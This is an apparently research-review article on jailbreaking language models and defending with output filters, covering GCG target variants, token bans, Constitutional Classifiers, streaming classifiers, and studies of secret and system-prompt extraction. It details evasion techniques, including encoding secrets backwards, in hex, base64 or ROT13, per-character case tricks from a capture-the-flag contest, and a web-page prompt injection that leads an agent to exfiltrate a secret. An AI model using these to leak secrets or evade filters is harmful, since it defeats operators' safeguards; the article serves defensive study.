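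The average covers far too many answers to compute exactly, so each round estimates it from at most four. These are the usual affirmative opening continued by the model, the model's most likely answer, one random answer, and the most likely harmful answer found so far. The judge scores them, and each answer's weight is its score minus the average of the other three. The search then looks for changes to the prompt that make answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. If the scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first answer gets a weight of 0.8 and each of the others about −0.27. This is a version of REINFORCE, a 1992 method for training systems by reward.

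On 200 harmful requests, replacing the usual target with the reward raised GCG's success rate from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 and from 35% to 73% on Llama 3, with GCG's other settings unchanged. The rate also rose on two Gemma models and on Vicuna, where the usual target already worked 86% of the time. Geisler and colleagues then attacked a version of Llama 3 defended by circuit breaking, which retrains the model to withstand harmful requests. The attack succeeded 2% of the time with the usual target and 23% of the time with the reward.

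In one attack on Llama 3, a randomly sampled answer was harmful at step 7 of the search, and by step 17 the model's most likely answer was harmful too. The usual opening became somewhat more likely until step 17 and less likely afterwards. It helped the search get started, but the harmful answers didn't depend on it.

The judge is the main weakness of these results. Geisler and colleagues used HarmBench's judge both to guide the search and to count successes, but in Zhu and colleagues' test this judge had counted many harmless answers from newer models as successes. A search that maximises the judge's score may exploit its errors, so some of the reported gain could be false. Geisler and colleagues did check random examples and found no systematic problem. Each round also takes roughly 2 to 11 times as long as a normal GCG round, because the model has to generate whole answers.

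### Targets that change during the search

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a target string but replaces it as the search goes on. In each round, the model writes 30 answers to the current prompt, sampled with high randomness. A scorer rates them for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal, and the first 20 tokens of the best answer become the next target. The next round begins after at most ten updates to the prompt. If no answer is harmful enough to use, the number of answers doubles, up to 100. Because each target comes from the model's own answers, the model is already fairly likely to produce it before the search starts aiming for it.

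With a limit of 300 updates, this method succeeded on an average of 98.8% of requests across four open models, compared with 53.2% for the best of four other methods. Without a limit, it succeeded on every request for all 40 open models in a larger test. An unlimited search will reach 100% whenever success is possible, so the number of rounds is more informative than the success rate. The method took about two rounds on average for Llama-3-8B and 65 for GPT-OSS-20B, on which GCG had succeeded only 4.0% of the time in Tan and colleagues' test.

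The scoring may inflate these figures. The final judge rates the same five qualities as the scorer that picks the targets. Harmfulness counts for 0.4 of the total and the other four qualities for 0.15 each, and an answer needs 0.6 to pass. A completely harmless answer with full marks for the other four would therefore count as a successful attack.

Xiu and colleagues also tested AdvPrefix's selected openings and found much less benefit than Zhu and colleagues had. On Llama 3, the selected openings succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 42% for GCG's usual target. Averaged over four models, the selected openings did slightly better, at 29.0% against 25.5%. Xiu and colleagues allowed 300 updates, while Zhu and colleagues allowed 1,000. AdvPrefix often picks openings that are unlikely at first, so a short search may not reach them. The two studies also used different judges and requests. A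 better fixed target doesn't improve every attack, but the usual opening is not the only one that works.

### What a ban on the usual opening does to a search

The effect of banning "Sure, here is" depends on whether the ban is in place when the attacker searches for a suffix. If the attacker searches on a copy of the model without the ban, the search works as usual, and the ban only takes effect when the attacker uses the suffix on the filtered model. Whether the attack still works then depends on the model's next most likely opening.

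An attack needs the blocked phrase if it searches for a suffix on the filtered model and aims only at that phrase. The search then fails completely, because every suffix has the same infinite loss.

An attacker can change the target phrase, and Zhu and colleagues' test with "Here is" suggests that on Llama 3 the replacement would be easier to reach than the original. The other two methods wouldn't need a new phrase from the attacker. Both learn from answers the model writes during the search, and under a token ban those answers won't have the banned opening. Geisler and colleagues' method also includes the usual opening among its samples, but an attacker could replace it with any other.

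This is a prediction, because none of the three studies ran a search with a ban on the model's output. Xiu and colleagues tested their attack against three defences, all of which check or alter the prompt. A ban might make the remaining openings harder to reach or lead the model to refuse more often, but no experiment here measured the size of either effect.

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case of shallow training that also fits a token ban. Let $h$ be a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. The probability of the answer is

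$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\,p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training could reduce the first factor to 0 and leave the second at 1. The model would then never give this answer on its own, but it would still complete it every time if something else supplied the first token. A ban on $h_1$ also changes only the first factor. If a different first token leads to much the same continuation, the model still produces the harmful content, with a different opening.

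The way an answer opens influences the rest of it, which can also help the operator. If a ban leaves a refusal as the most likely opening, the rest of the answer will probably be a refusal too, as it was when Qi and colleagues started a base model's answers with refusal phrases. Banning a few openings can therefore block more than the listed words, unless the attacker finds a prompt that makes the most likely remaining opening something other than a refusal.

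### Training that reaches beyond the opening

A developer can also train the model to stop after it has started to comply. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions so that the model would keep its other abilities.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
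| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, requests from the original GCG work | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, the researchers' own requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

Scores on six tests of general ability changed by at most 2.3 points. However, the GCG attacks still used the usual kind of target, and Qi and colleagues warn that attacks designed for the new model might get past its training.

Zhu and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this. The newer models in their tests often began with the usual opening and then corrected themselves, which suggests deeper training, but they corrected themselves much less often after other openings. The researchers suspect that developers had trained these models specifically on the usual opening. Such training, like a blocklist, covers only the openings that somebody thought of. Qi and colleagues' training examples start with real harmful answers instead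 of a stock phrase, so their effect may carry over better to other openings, but neither Zhu and colleagues nor Geisler and colleagues attacked the model trained on them.

Later work extends safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Averaged over three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, and it also made the models more resistant to prefilling. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) train a model to assess both the request and its own text as it writes, and report an overhead of less than 20%.

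Models may already hold much of the information this requires. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that inserts, partway through an answer, the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. The model's internal state at those tokens distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones far more clearly than its state at the last word it wrote, and the difference grows as the answer gets longer. The model can thus continue a harmful answer even though its internal state clearly shows that it is harmful.

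Prateek Mittal, who worked on the study with Qi, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper safety training is necessary for a more robust defence but not enough on its own.

### Harmless text before the harmful part

Checking only the start of each answer takes little computing time and lets the filter stop an answer before the user has read much of it. But an answer can begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. For example, "I can't share the secret word. But since you asked, it's penguin" would pass any filter that reads only the first sentence.

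Geisler and colleagues saw some answers to their attacks begin with a few sentences of refusal and then give the attacker the requested content. They mention an example but don't say how many answers did this. A ban on compliant openings would have no effect on such an answer, and a check for refusal phrases would record the attack as a failure.

Without an adversarial prompt, chat models seem rarely to give a harmful answer after a harmless start. When Qi and colleagues started answers with "I cannot", the base version of Llama-2-7B still went on to write something harmful 16.4% of the time, but the chat version never did. The answers that Geisler and colleagues describe came from a search that rewards harmful content and doesn't require a particular opening. If a filter blocked every answer with a suspicious start, the only harmful answers left for such a search to find would be those with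 a harmless start.

An attacker could also deliberately choose a target string that opens harmlessly, with a polite refusal, and then turns to the request. This target would be longer than usual, and longer openings tend to be less likely before the search begins, so the search might need more rounds or a longer suffix. None of these studies tested this approach against a filter that checks only the start of the output.

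Checking the whole answer closes this gap, but the user has to wait until the model finishes writing. If the filter checks the text as the model writes it, the user may read part of a harmful answer before the filter has enough text to block it.

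## Filters that read an answer for meaning

An output classifier learns from examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, then scores how likely each new answer is to be unacceptable. The filter blocks the answer if the score exceeds a threshold. With suitable training examples, a classifier guarding the secret word "penguin" could block "the flightless black-and-white bird that lives in Antarctica", and perhaps the Finnish "pingviini" too, even if neither is on a list of banned phrases.

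In exchange, the operator has to accept statistical errors. A string filter for "penguin" catches the plain word every time, but a classifier may give the word a low score for reasons nobody can trace, or block a harmless answer about zoos. A lower threshold catches more leaks but also blocks more harmless answers. No threshold avoids both errors if some harmless answers score higher than some leaks. A classifier is also a model that an attacker can target, as Kolter's group did with Llama Guard.

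An output filter can let a doubtful prompt through and block the answer only if the model complies. This is an advantage over checking only prompts, because, as *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out, a prompt filter has to reject every prompt that could produce harm from any model.

### Finished answers and streamed answers

Chatbots usually stream an answer, showing it to the user as the model writes it. Classifiers such as Llama Guard normally assess the complete answer. A streaming classifier instead scores the unfinished answer repeatedly, and the software stops the stream if a score gets too high.

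Suppose a model writes a 400-token answer at 50 tokens per second. The first 199 tokens describe Antarctic wildlife, and the harmful part begins at the 200th. The classifier needs ten more tokens to detect the harm, so it can flag the answer at the 210th token at the earliest.

| When the filter checks | Wait before the first word | Harmful tokens the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the answer is finished | 8 seconds | 0 |
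| Every 50 tokens | None | 50 |
| Every token | None | 10 |
| Every token, with the latest 20 held back | 0.4 seconds | 0 |

If the filter raises an alarm $d$ tokens after the harmful part begins and the software holds back $b$ tokens, the user receives $\max(0,\,d-b)$ harmful tokens. Ten tokens can reveal a password but not a long set of instructions, so streaming without a delay is riskier for short secrets.

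Scoring every token also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one token in 33% of harmless 400-token answers. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that can wait for $k$ harmful tokens before it stops the answer. With $k=3$, the share of harmless answers stopped would fall to 0.8%. The benefit would be smaller in practice because errors tend to cluster. A higher $k$ also lets more harmful text through.

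*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a classifier called StreamGuard to predict how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished answer are. In the example, it might stop the answer at token 180 if the text was clearly leading up to the secret. The paper reports that StreamGuard intervened on time more often and missed fewer harmful answers than a comparable streaming filter trained to find the point where harm begins. However, stopping early also cuts off some answers that would have ended harmlessly.

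### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combined a streaming output classifier with a prompt classifier to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. Someone attempting a complex process needs many correct answers, so a method that works on only a few questions is much less useful to them.

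The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers used it to produce training data.

1. A model without refusal training writes questions on the listed topics, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples, so that the same content appears in many forms.
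3. A model writes new attacks based on descriptions of known ones.
4. The researchers add a pool of harmless conversations and train language models to classify the whole collection.

Unlike normalisation, this training aims to make the classifier recognise content even in disguises nobody anticipated. Detection generally improved when the training data included more kinds of disguise, and also with more data and larger classifiers.

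For an answer of tokens $t_1$ to $t_T$ with label $y$, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, the main part of the output classifier's loss is

$$\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The sum covers every position, so the classifier learns to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer will be harmful. During training, the researchers gradually replaced the score at each position with the highest score so far, because the software can't reverse a decision to stop.

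They then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more between them. None of the attacks they reported got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, far too much for a real product.

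One reported attack seemed to succeed until the researchers found a software fault that had released up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. An operator therefore has to test how quickly the whole system stops, as well as how quickly the classifier flags an answer.

A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks on questions about chemical weapons, using disguises absent from its training data:

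| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 86% | Under 5% |
| Added refusals on ordinary traffic | None | 0.38 percentage points |
| Added computing cost | None | 23.7% |

The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The people in the reward programme never attacked this version, so the encouraging result against human attackers and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

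The researchers also checked how often harmful text would reach a user before the stream stopped. For each answer the output classifier blocked, they cut the text at the token where the score first crossed the threshold and had a language model judge the part a user would have received. That part contained harmful information in 117 of about 10,000 attempts, or 1.17%.

A further test used a random sample of prompts from the reward programme. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary refusal training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier accounts for most of the reduction, but the researchers added it first, so the figures don't show how well the output classifier would work alone.

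### Scoring the answer together with the prompt

A classifier that receives only the answer can't detect that "penguin" and "sparrow" have been swapped. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt while the model writes. The all-or-nothing theorem doesn't cover this kind of filter.

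The exchange classifier took 50% more computation to run than the earlier pair, because a larger model now processed the answers. To reduce the computation, the researchers put a linear probe in front of it. A language model already computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far, and the probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results. For a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, they estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

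In the final system, the probe scores every conversation and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because it doesn't block anything by itself.

Training the probe raises a problem that the 200-token example illustrates. Suppose two training answers share the same harmless first 199 tokens and only one then turns harmful. With equal weight on every token, the loss pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared part, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at token $t$ by

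$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's logit averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a setting fixed at 1. A token with an average logit of −4 gets about a thousandth of the weight of one with an average of 3, so the probe can score the harmless beginning as harmless with almost no penalty. Averaging also prevents a single odd token from stopping an answer.

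The researchers compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
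| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline claim is a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still very large. The paper also contrasts the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the separate classifiers in this comparison refused only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of that improvement.

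There is less evidence on security. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with about four expected at the separate classifiers' rate. A difference that small could be due to chance, and the systems also protected different models. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, so determined attackers have defeated learned classifiers too. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

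### Six filters against existing attacks

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters with 417 harmful prompts and ten kinds of attack on five small open models and two commercial ones. The attacks included AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, which searches a branching set of rewritten prompts. Others disguise the request, such as DrAttack, which splits it into parts, and CodeChameleon, which presents it as a programming task. They didn't test GCG.

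Most attacks worked on the open model Mistral-7B, so its results show most clearly how the filters handled harmful answers. The table covers Llama Guard and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter without further training.

| Attack | Success without a filter | Llama Guard: prompts flagged | Llama Guard: answers flagged | Llama Guard: neither flagged | o3: prompts flagged | o3: answers flagged | o3: neither flagged |
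|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 98% | 67% | 81% | 13% | 23% | 86% | 5% |
| PAIR | 94% | 87% | 76% | 9% | 73% | 98% | 0% |
| TAP | 98% | 87% | 69% | 8% | 99% | 95% | 1% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 58% | 31% | 26% | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| CodeChameleon | 42% | 43% | 74% | 20% | 99% | 75% | 0% |

Checking both the prompt and the answer caught more than either check alone. With Llama Guard, the output check did better on CodeChameleon and the input check did better on TAP. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 3% of the CodeChameleon prompts but 36% of the answers, presumably because CodeChameleon disguises the request better than it disguises the reply.

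An attempt can escape both checks and still fail, if the model refuses or writes something useless. A filter can therefore be right to flag few answers. For example, one attack never succeeded on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama Guard flagged none of the resulting answers.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested, and that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. The attacks in this comparison took no account of the filters, however, and one of the filters with the highest detection rates was useless. The researchers tested all six on plain harmful prompts and on harmless prompts about similar topics:

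| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard flagged everything, so its near-perfect detection of jailbreak prompts is no evidence that it can recognise them. The other filters' false alarm rates would probably be lower on everyday traffic, because these harmless prompts were unusually difficult. One was a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved, which is a question about history.

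Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. PromptGuard reportedly flagged 99% of PAIR prompts to GPT-4o, yet 29% of the attempts escaped both of its checks. These figures can't both be right. The paper's table lists running times of 0.028 seconds per sample for Llama Guard and 7.22 seconds for o3, but its text gives the same numbers in milliseconds. Seconds are more plausible for a reasoning model, and users would notice a seven-second delay in a chat.

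### Classifiers in use in 2026

Developers now use classifiers on their most capable models, mainly for biology and cybersecurity, but they usually describe their safeguards as a whole without separating the output filter's contribution. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers that include training, safeguards that block content, and monitoring. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2025 systems first used a fast classifier to detect sensitive topics, then one that uses more compute when needed.

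In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI claims its "strongest safeguards yet" for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in that model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI also reports in the card that it adjusted the model's refusals after the model became less resistant to jailbreaks.

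Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the model's classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution", although they cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar temporary safety margin for cybersecurity. In both cases, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but it may have found less severe ones.

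Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2. They block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and a different Claude model answers instead. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were equally robust. The drop doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

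## Filtering known secrets

Classifiers make some errors, but they cover content that nobody can list. An operator can list the exact passwords, access keys or account numbers to protect, so a string filter suits these values much better than it suits harmful advice.

Suppose a chatbot's system prompt contains the access key "kR7mQz94TbXw2LpV", which opens a database. A paraphrase of the key is useless because the database accepts only those sixteen characters in that order. The secret word "penguin" is harder to protect, since a description of the bird gives it away. A filter for the key will also practically never block an ordinary answer by mistake, because there are about $5\times10^{28}$ strings of sixteen letters and digits.

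The filter is most dependable when nobody is attacking. If a model helping a customer fix a configuration file copies the key from the file into its answer, it will almost certainly do so in plain form, and the filter will catch it. An attacker can try to evade the filter by asking for the key backwards or with a hyphen after each character.

### An attacker that learns from its failures

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for exact matching. The researchers put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. A second model tried to extract them. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off, and the attacking model could only send messages and read replies.

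1. The attacking model writes ten prompts. In the first round it picks randomly from more than 40 strategies, such as posing as an auditor.
2. The chatbot answers each prompt, and software scores the answers from 0 to 1.
3. The five best attacks go into the next round, along with patterns in the chatbot's replies.
4. The attacking model rewrites the best attacks, exploits the patterns and tries neglected strategies.

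Each secret in an answer adds 0.30 to the score, the chatbot's name adds 0.10, and each run of seven or more consecutive words from the system prompt adds 0.05. One request for a script to compare configuration files scored 0.10. A rewritten version that included a reason the script needed the real secrets scored 0.95.

The study covered nine set-ups, including one with no defence, which gave up the whole system prompt within 25 rounds. Deep and colleagues ran the others for up to 500 rounds and stopped early if a score reached 0.9:

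| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Checking prompts before the model reads them | 39 | 0.9 or more |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 0.9 or more |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 | 0.9 or more |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 | 0.9 or more |
| Security rules before and after the prompt | 277 | 0.9 or more |
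| Output filter | Never | 0 |
| All of the above | Never | 0 |
| All except the output filter | Never | 0.10 |

Several defences that failed had looked strong in a short test. For example, repeating the security rules before and after the prompt kept scores no worse than 0.05 in the first 25 rounds.

In a further test, Deep and colleagues ran the output filter alone and the full combination three times each, with 5,000 attacks per run. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 make 30,000, so the total doesn't match the design unless it refers to each set-up separately.

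### Why the filter scored zero

The filter blocks an answer if it contains substrings of the system prompt. Scoring detects leaks in nearly the same way, by searching for the secrets, the name and the seven-word runs. If the filter's list covers everything the scoring searches for, the filter removes every answer that would have counted as a leak. The leak count would then be zero however many attacks were run, so a large number of attacks would show only that the software works.

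The same score guided the attack. If the chatbot had written a key backwards, the attempt would have scored zero, just like a refusal, and the score wouldn't have led the search to build on it. The attacking model also received information about the chatbot's replies, so it might have noticed a reversed key anyway. But with the filter on, every attempt scored zero, so the scores couldn't guide the search.

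Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both their filter and their score miss paraphrases, and would also miss secrets that are encoded or spelled out character by character. They omit this qualification from their headline claim of zero leaks.

The comparison without the filter is weaker evidence about secrets than it seems. When the researchers removed the filter from the full combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, with a highest score of 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so none of those answers contained a secret in plain form. The leaks must have been the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions. By this score, the other defences together kept all three secrets for 500 rounds without the filter, although each had failed alone.

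In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent that summarises web pages and can send data to other sites. The agent held a made-up secret that it was supposed to protect. The attacker controlled only the web page, which told the agent to attach the secret to an outgoing request as an "integrity signature". An exact-match guard stopped any request that carried the secret to an untrusted site.

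On ordinary attacks the guard let nothing through, but Rahman and Kim call those zeros "the definition restated", because the guard blocked exactly what they counted as a leak. They then changed the page so that it asked for the secret in a different form, and decoded each request before scoring it. A second guard removed separators and undid several encodings before it looked for the secret. Each form got 20 trials:

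| Form of the secret | Leaks, no guard | Leaks, exact-match guard | Leaks, decoding guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hyphens between characters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spaces between characters | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| ROT13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hexadecimal and base64 are standard ways of writing computer data as ordinary characters, and ROT13 moves every letter 13 places in the alphabet. Over the first six forms, the exact-match guard lowered the average leak rate only from 56.7% to 50.0%, and the whole reduction came from the plain form. The decoding guard stopped all six because its designers had anticipated them, but it failed on ROT13, which they had deliberately left out. Trying all 25 alphabet shifts would have caught ROT13, but not other kinds of code that the designers hadn't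 anticipated.

Two other encodings that the decoding guard didn't cover, a three-letter shift and base32, never produced a leak. When Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o directly to encode the secret, it got the three-letter shift right every time but never got base32 right. The model's encoding ability therefore limited the attacker somewhat, but it doesn't explain why the three-letter shift failed to produce a leak.

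These attacks were hand-written, and a short made-up value is easier to encode than a long document. Still, the contrast shows how much the score matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* describes a similar precaution. When its tests ask for a system prompt in Base64 or Morse code, GPT-4.1 decodes the answer before the leak is measured.

Deep and colleagues found that instructions to keep a secret, however emphatic, failed against a persistent attacker within 300 rounds when used alone. A string filter blocks the secret in its plain form even if an attacker has persuaded the model to reveal it. An operator who has put a key in a system prompt should therefore have such a filter, but shouldn't conclude that the key is safe from someone who asks for it backwards.

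Six of the seven authors give addresses at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools by name. Swept AI benefits if readers believe that untested defences fail, but it has less to gain from praising a filter that any programmer can write. The circular score is therefore a better reason for caution than the commercial interest.

### A contest over six characters

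A contest at SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning, evaluated output filtering under adaptive pressure two years before Deep and colleagues wrote that nobody had done so. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that 163 teams registered to protect or steal a six-character secret made of letters and digits, placed in the system prompt of either GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-70B.

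A defending team could combine three measures, each limited to 512 characters:

- extra instructions in the system prompt;
- a code filter, written in Python, that received the secret, the conversation and the model's answer, and could change the answer;
- a model filter, which was a second request to a language model to check or rewrite the answer.

The organisers tested each defence on ordinary questions and rejected those that made the chatbot much less useful. This ruled out a chatbot that refuses everything. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted.

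Attackers could first practise without limit on every defence, with secrets chosen at random. In the scored phase, each defence had a fixed secret, and each team had ten guesses at it. A correct guess earned more points if the team had used fewer conversations. The score did not depend on how the model revealed the secret, so attackers had good reason to try codes, hints and fragments. This scoring avoids the circularity in the 2026 study because it measures whether the attacker learned the secret.

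Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. 5,461 of the 137,063 conversations (4%) ended in a correct guess, and 35 teams extracted at least one secret. The low success rate gives defenders little protection, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

The best defences put false secrets in the system prompt as decoys and used the code filter to remove both the real secret and simple variations of it. One filter also looked for base64, base32 and hexadecimal versions. Two of the three winning teams also changed the capitalisation of the whole answer, which destroyed information the attacker needed because the secrets were case-sensitive. A secret with five letters and one digit has 32 possible capitalisations, and ten guesses would find the right one only 31% of the time. In some defences, a model filter then restored normal capitals to keep ordinary answers readable.

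Attackers got the model to indicate each letter's case separately from the letter itself. One winning team asked the model to put each character on its own line and say whether it was a digit, a lower-case letter or an upper-case letter. Another had the model write a word beginning with each character and repeat it four times for lower case or five times for upper case, so the number of repetitions showed the case even if the capitals were changed. Others asked for one or two characters at a time, or for their character codes.

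Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues conclude that filtering "is likely to be evaded", even when the defender knows exactly what to protect and the secret is short. The contest is good evidence for this, although it favoured the attackers in some ways. Defenders had to fit their code into 512 characters and couldn't update it once the attacks began. Filters were optional, and the total of 44 broken defences doesn't show how much each measure contributed. Most attackers were people adapting their requests by hand, rather than algorithms searching for trigger strings.

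The contest offers some further evidence that capable models may be harder to filter. Six of the seven best defences used Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following instructions to keep the secret. One winning team suggests that Llama-2 leaked the secret more easily but usually altered it only slightly, so a filter could catch it. Once an attack worked on GPT-3.5, the model could follow more complicated instructions for disguising the secret.

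One of the winning teams suggested checking whether the secret's characters appear in order anywhere in an answer, or across several answers. This would catch the lists and repeated words, but it suits only some secrets. The letters of "penguin" appear in order in most paragraphs of a few hundred letters, so the filter would block many harmless answers. A random string with several digits and capitals would cause fewer false alarms.

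### Filtering whole system prompts

An attacker may want the system prompt's instructions themselves rather than a key hidden in them. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a filter for this case on five models and three collections of system prompts. The filter replaces an answer with a refusal if the answer contains the full system prompt or a long enough run of its words. It resembles the five-word filter of Zhang and colleagues, but the length of the run is adjustable.

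The researchers wrote three attack prompts by hand. One gives step-by-step instructions for printing the system prompt, another shows examples of the desired answer, and the third places the request between two harmless questions. They counted an attack as successful if the answer's cosine similarity to the original system prompt was at least 0.9. This measure compares lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text, so it can detect a close paraphrase that a substring search would miss.

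The filter worked well on these attacks. On Llama-3, it lowered the success rate of the step-by-step attack on one collection from 99.04% to 0.16%. In 40 of the 45 combinations of model, collection and attack, the success rate fell below 5%. The other five all involved a collection of very short prompts, where one attack on Llama-3 still succeeded 32.28% of the time, down from 67.32%. Das and colleagues don't explain why the filter did worse on this collection. A short prompt contains few long runs of words, so a small change in wording may leave the filter nothing to match.

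The filter also worked more consistently across models than a security rule in the system prompt. The rule reduced the success rate of every attack on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 to 0%, but left success rates of 65% to 75% on Gemma-2. The filter kept success rates on Gemma-2 below 21% because it didn't depend on the model following instructions.

These attacks asked for the prompt's original wording, which is what the filter blocks. None asked for an encoded version, which the similarity measure would probably have missed. The measure also compares whole texts, so an answer that revealed only a password from a long prompt would have counted as a failed attack. The study therefore shows that filtering stops requests for an exact copy, but it gives little information about attackers who would accept the prompt in another form.

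### What a blocked answer reveals

A filter can also help an attacker who knows nothing about the secret except that the filter protects it. Suppose a chatbot repeats "sparrow", "pelican" and "ostrich" when a user asks it to, but its answer disappears when the user asks for "penguin". The user now has good reason to think that "penguin" is on the filter's list, even though the model has revealed nothing.

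Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, call this kind of leak a side channel because it comes from the software around the model. They studied filters that stop a model from reproducing its training data. If such a filter works perfectly, any passage the model writes can't be in the training data. If a passage doesn't appear, the filter may have blocked it, or the model may have produced other words. To rule out the second explanation, the attacker repeats the passage several times in the prompt and stops just before its end. A capable model will almost always complete the pattern, so if the ending doesn't appear, the filter has probably blocked it.

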